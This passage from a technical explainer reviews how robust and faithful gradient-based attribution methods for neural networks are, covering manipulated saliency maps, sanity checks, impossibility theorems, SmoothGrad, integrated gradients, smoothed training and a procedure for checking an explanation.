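If each input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With d equal weights, that is ε√d. The same change per value therefore has about seven times as much effect on an image with 150,528 values as on one with 3,072. This fits the finding that maps for small images were more robust. However, the single-unit model multiplies all the slopes by the same factor, so it can't explain why the ranking of the pixels changes.

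Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing what the new map would look like. They adjusted an image by gradient descent to bring its map closer to a target map, with a penalty for changing the network's output. In one case, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

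They traced the problem to curvature. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns sharply over a short distance along the surface, the surface must be strongly curved. For networks with smooth activation functions, they proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it.

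Other explanation methods besides gradients have this weakness. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added noise to images of handwritten digits and found that the class probabilities barely changed while the explanations varied considerably. The explanations changed most for methods that cover parts of the image and for LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input.

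Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient is correct at both the original and the altered image, and that the network's behavior changes quickly between them. Each map therefore remains valid for small changes to its own image. But a doctor who uses a map to decide which part of a scan to biopsy is relying on it to hold for any scan that looks the same.

### Maps that survive randomised weights

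A map can also be too stable. If it explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are removed. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training examples, then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

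Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, randomisation reduced the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores to almost zero, but the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the maps because of the input itself. For example, gradient times input gives a black pixel with a value of zero a score of zero whatever its slope, so a white digit on a black background remains visible even if the slopes are random.

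Later work has made the test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. When the experimenters put several objects in each image and trained the network to classify only one of them, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the original test on an image transformer. One method's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals after complete randomisation, even though they were produced by different routes through the network.

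Passing is only a minimum requirement. The Jacobian at A depends entirely on the network's weights, but it still gives the wrong answer for a step of 2.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some popular explanations can be no better than guessing at how a model behaves near an input. The main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others.

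Even in a model with one input, an attribution score may not show whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) be 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both functions equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of 1 for both at x = 1. But raising x slightly from there increases f and decreases g. The slopes at that point, 1 for f and −1 for g, show the difference.

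The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions:

- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.
- The possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways under comparison near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Some rules use only an input's score to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Under these assumptions, any such rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, the same total that a coin toss achieves.

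The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical models. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tested how well the scores predicted whether raising the input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image test is unusual because it changes a single pixel, and few people want an explanation at that scale.

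The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these correctly identify sensitive inputs if the change is small enough. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear. Querying the model repeatedly also works. For models whose output can't change faster than their input, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that if some combination of changes of up to 5% in ten inputs alters the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 queries would detect it more than 90% of the time. A user who already knows exactly which change to test needs only one query.

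*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different negative result for simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also shows that scoring whole groups of inputs can succeed where individual scores fail.

### Recent tests by intervention

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of changing 116 features inside a language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. For a linear classifier that reads the features, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third gradient-based score had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but their correlation with the direction was −0.05, which was not statistically significant. The classifier's weights, which are its slopes, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. Slopes were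 also the better guide to direction in the earlier comparisons of sensitivity with contribution.

Two explanations can pass the same test and still disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the location with the highest gradient score changed the network's next choice in about half of the steps. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT performed almost identically on average, but the three methods highlighted different kinds of input. The test supports the claim that the top location matters, but it doesn't show which kind of information the network relies on.

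### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of an input, each with random noise added. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives the usual reason, which is that if the gradient fluctuates sharply over short distances, its average in the neighbourhood is more meaningful than its value at one point.

The result is an exact gradient, but of a different model. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove that averaging gradients over Gaussian noise gives the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the original model's average output over the same noise:

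E[∇f(x + z)] = ∇ E[f(x + z)].

They also prove that if the original output always lies between −F and F, the blurred model's gradients at two inputs differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between those inputs, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ therefore divides this limit by four.

In the example network, noise sometimes switches a unit off, so the average slope for each unit is the probability that it stays active. The table shows how this changes the explanation at A.

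| Standard deviation of the noise | Average Jacobian | Predicted rise if x₂ increases by 0.5 | Predicted rise if x₂ increases by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | (1.99, 0.01) | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 | (1.74, 0.22) | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Actual rise | | 0 | 1 |

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 shows that x₂ can matter, which the plain Jacobian doesn't show. But it makes the prediction for the small step worse and predicts less than half of the change for the large step. More noise doesn't help, because a standard deviation of 3 reduces the slope for x₂ to 0.17. SmoothGrad averages over changes in every direction, but the question is about increasing x₂ alone.

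*Playing the Network Backward* measured the benefits and drawbacks for an image transformer on 565 photographs and tested stability on 200 of them. SmoothGrad used 50 noisy copies of each image.

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the map after small changes to the image (lower is better) | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| Attribution that falls on the object (higher is better) | 0.41 | 0.52 |
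| Score for removing the highest-ranked pixels (lower is better) | 8.08 | 7.02 |
| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 1.12 |

Smoothing made the map about twice as stable, but computing it took 56 times as long. The pixel-removal score also improved, which suggests that smoothing did more than make the maps look tidier. Two methods based on relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution, did better than SmoothGrad on all four measures.

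Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network by replacing each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, a curve that approaches the ReLU as β increases, while keeping the weights. With β = 1, the Jacobians at the two nearby points (1.5, 1.45) and (1.45, 1.55) become (1.46, 0.44) and (1.43, 0.48), and the angle between them falls from 45 degrees to about 2. This takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 of each for SmoothGrad. It largely undid their manipulations, and the smoothed explanations were also harder to attack directly. As with SmoothGrad, though, the slopes are no longer those of the network that makes the predictions.

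### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages slopes along a line instead of around a point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines the score of input i as

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where x′ is the baseline, such as a black image.

In a ReLU network without biases, a baseline of zero makes the integral unnecessary. Scaling the input doesn't change which units are active, so the Jacobian is the same all along the line from zero to x, and the score is the slope times the input. At A, both methods give (4, 0), and neither shows the effect of a large increase in x₂.

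*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this by removing the biases from standard image classifiers. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the scores needed one gradient instead of the many that integrated gradients normally requires. In ordinary networks with biases, the single-gradient method and integrated gradients gave very different scores.

Integrated gradients is more useful when the slope changes along the line from the baseline to the input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient times input gives x a score of 0. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and integrated gradients gives x a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

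The baseline can also be the alternative the user has in mind. To compare A with (2, 3), we use (2, 3) as the baseline. Only x₂ changes, and the output's average slope with respect to x₂ along the line is 0.5, so the score for x₂ is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which matches the fall in the output from 5 to 4. The score explains the difference between those two inputs, and a different baseline would give a different score.

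In the token-removal tests in *Jacobian Scopes*, integrated gradients rarely justified its extra computation. It used 20 points along each line, so it needed about 20 times as many backward passes as gradient times input. Across 12 combinations of language model and dataset, it did clearly better in one, about equally well in five and worse in six. Those tests used a null baseline, which may be a poor reference for text because a sequence of blank embeddings is unlike anything in the training data.

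### Training a smoother model

Another option is to change the model so that its slopes vary less. Wang and colleagues add a penalty for curvature during training. Because of the softmax, a ReLU network's training loss is curved even inside a linear region. If J is the Jacobian of the logits and p is the vector of class probabilities, the Hessian of the loss is

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

The penalty is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. Wang and colleagues report that it made explanations harder to manipulate without a significant loss of accuracy. But the formula leaves out the jumps in J at the borders between regions. Training can also reduce the penalty by making the network more confident, since diag(p) − ppᵀ approaches zero as one probability approaches 1. The slopes of the logits could still vary as much as before.

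In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) smoothed the activation functions before training instead of after it. They measured how grainy each map was by its average spatial frequency. On an image classifier with ReLUs, the plain gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286, a difference of 0.104 that they call the explanation gap. On a classifier trained with smooth activations, the plain gradient scored 0.202 and SmoothGrad 0.196. The smooth network's plain gradient was therefore less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and it was still the gradient of the network that makes the predictions.

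The smooth networks train more slowly. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped all the networks at a fixed accuracy to make the comparison fair, so the results don't show whether the smooth networks would eventually have been as accurate as the ReLU ones. The explanation gap compares only how grainy two maps are. For example, integrated gradients had a gap of just 0.007 on the ReLU network, even though its scores measure contributions instead of slopes.

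Adversarial training repeatedly finds small changes to the inputs that increase the network's loss, then trains the network on the changed inputs. If each input can change by at most ε, the largest increase in the loss is approximately ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss. For small changes, adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on those slopes. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks trained this way were also easier to interpret, but they did not measure this effect themselves. If finding each change takes ten forward and backward passes, adversarial training requires about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

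Smaller slopes aren't necessarily more consistent, since halving every slope leaves the coherence unchanged. So it helps to measure dispersion again after training, relative to the size of the slopes.

All these methods produce a new model. Its explanations apply to the original only where the two behave alike, so a hospital that wants the smoother slopes has to use the new model for its predictions too.

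### Averaging over retrained models

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same data. Its Jacobian is the average of theirs, which reduces the part of each slope that depends on the random seed. In the Singapore travel networks, the elasticity of driving with respect to its cost had a standard deviation of 5.0 across trainings. Averaging ten independent trainings would reduce this to 5.0/√10 = 1.6, and averaging 100 would reduce it to 0.5 but take 100 times as much training as a single network.

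Ensembles don't remove real curvature or errors that all the networks share. If every network has learned the same change of sign, as with temperature in the Madrid electricity model, their average will have it too. Averaging also gives extreme models a lot of influence. The average Jacobian of the three models that fitted the duplicated length measurements is (34, −32), almost entirely because the third model's slopes are (100, −98).

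The average describes the ensemble, which may differ from the model in use. If a bank makes decisions with a single network, an applicant's result depends on that network's slopes, including those that come from its random seed. The ensemble is better evidence of what the data support, and a large difference between the bank's network and the ensemble is a reason to distrust the network.

### A procedure for checking an explanation

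Suppose a model predicts patients' risk of heart disease, and its Jacobian suggests that lower blood pressure would reduce one patient's predicted risk. The steps below test how far that explanation holds.

1. Fix the claim. Write down the output, the inputs that change, the size of the change, and the patients and models that the claim covers. "Lowering blood pressure by 10 points would reduce this patient's predicted risk by 2 percentage points" is specific enough to test.
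2. Check the step size. Rerun the model with reductions of 2, 5 and 10 points, and compare each result with the Jacobian's prediction. If other inputs would realistically change too, change them together. Where the predictions fail, report the rerun results instead of the slope.
3. Measure dispersion if the claim covers more than one patient. Report the mean and standard deviation of the slope for blood pressure, and the share of patients for whom it is negative.
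4. Retrain the model several times with different random seeds. If networks with similar accuracy disagree about the sign, the slope describes one network and is weak evidence about the disease.
5. Compare subgroups, such as younger and older patients, using cases that played no part in choosing the groups. If the effects differ, give a separate result for each group.
6. Verify by intervention on new cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the common tests of faithfulness aren't equivalent, so the test has to match the claim. For a claim about the direction of an effect, change the input and see whether the output moves that way. For a claim about which inputs matter most, change the highest-scoring inputs and compare the effect with that of equally large changes to randomly chosen ones. Checking that the scores add up to the output isn't enough, because integrated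 gradients passes that test by design. These interventions test only the model, so a claim about what would happen to real patients needs evidence from a clinical trial or a comparable study.
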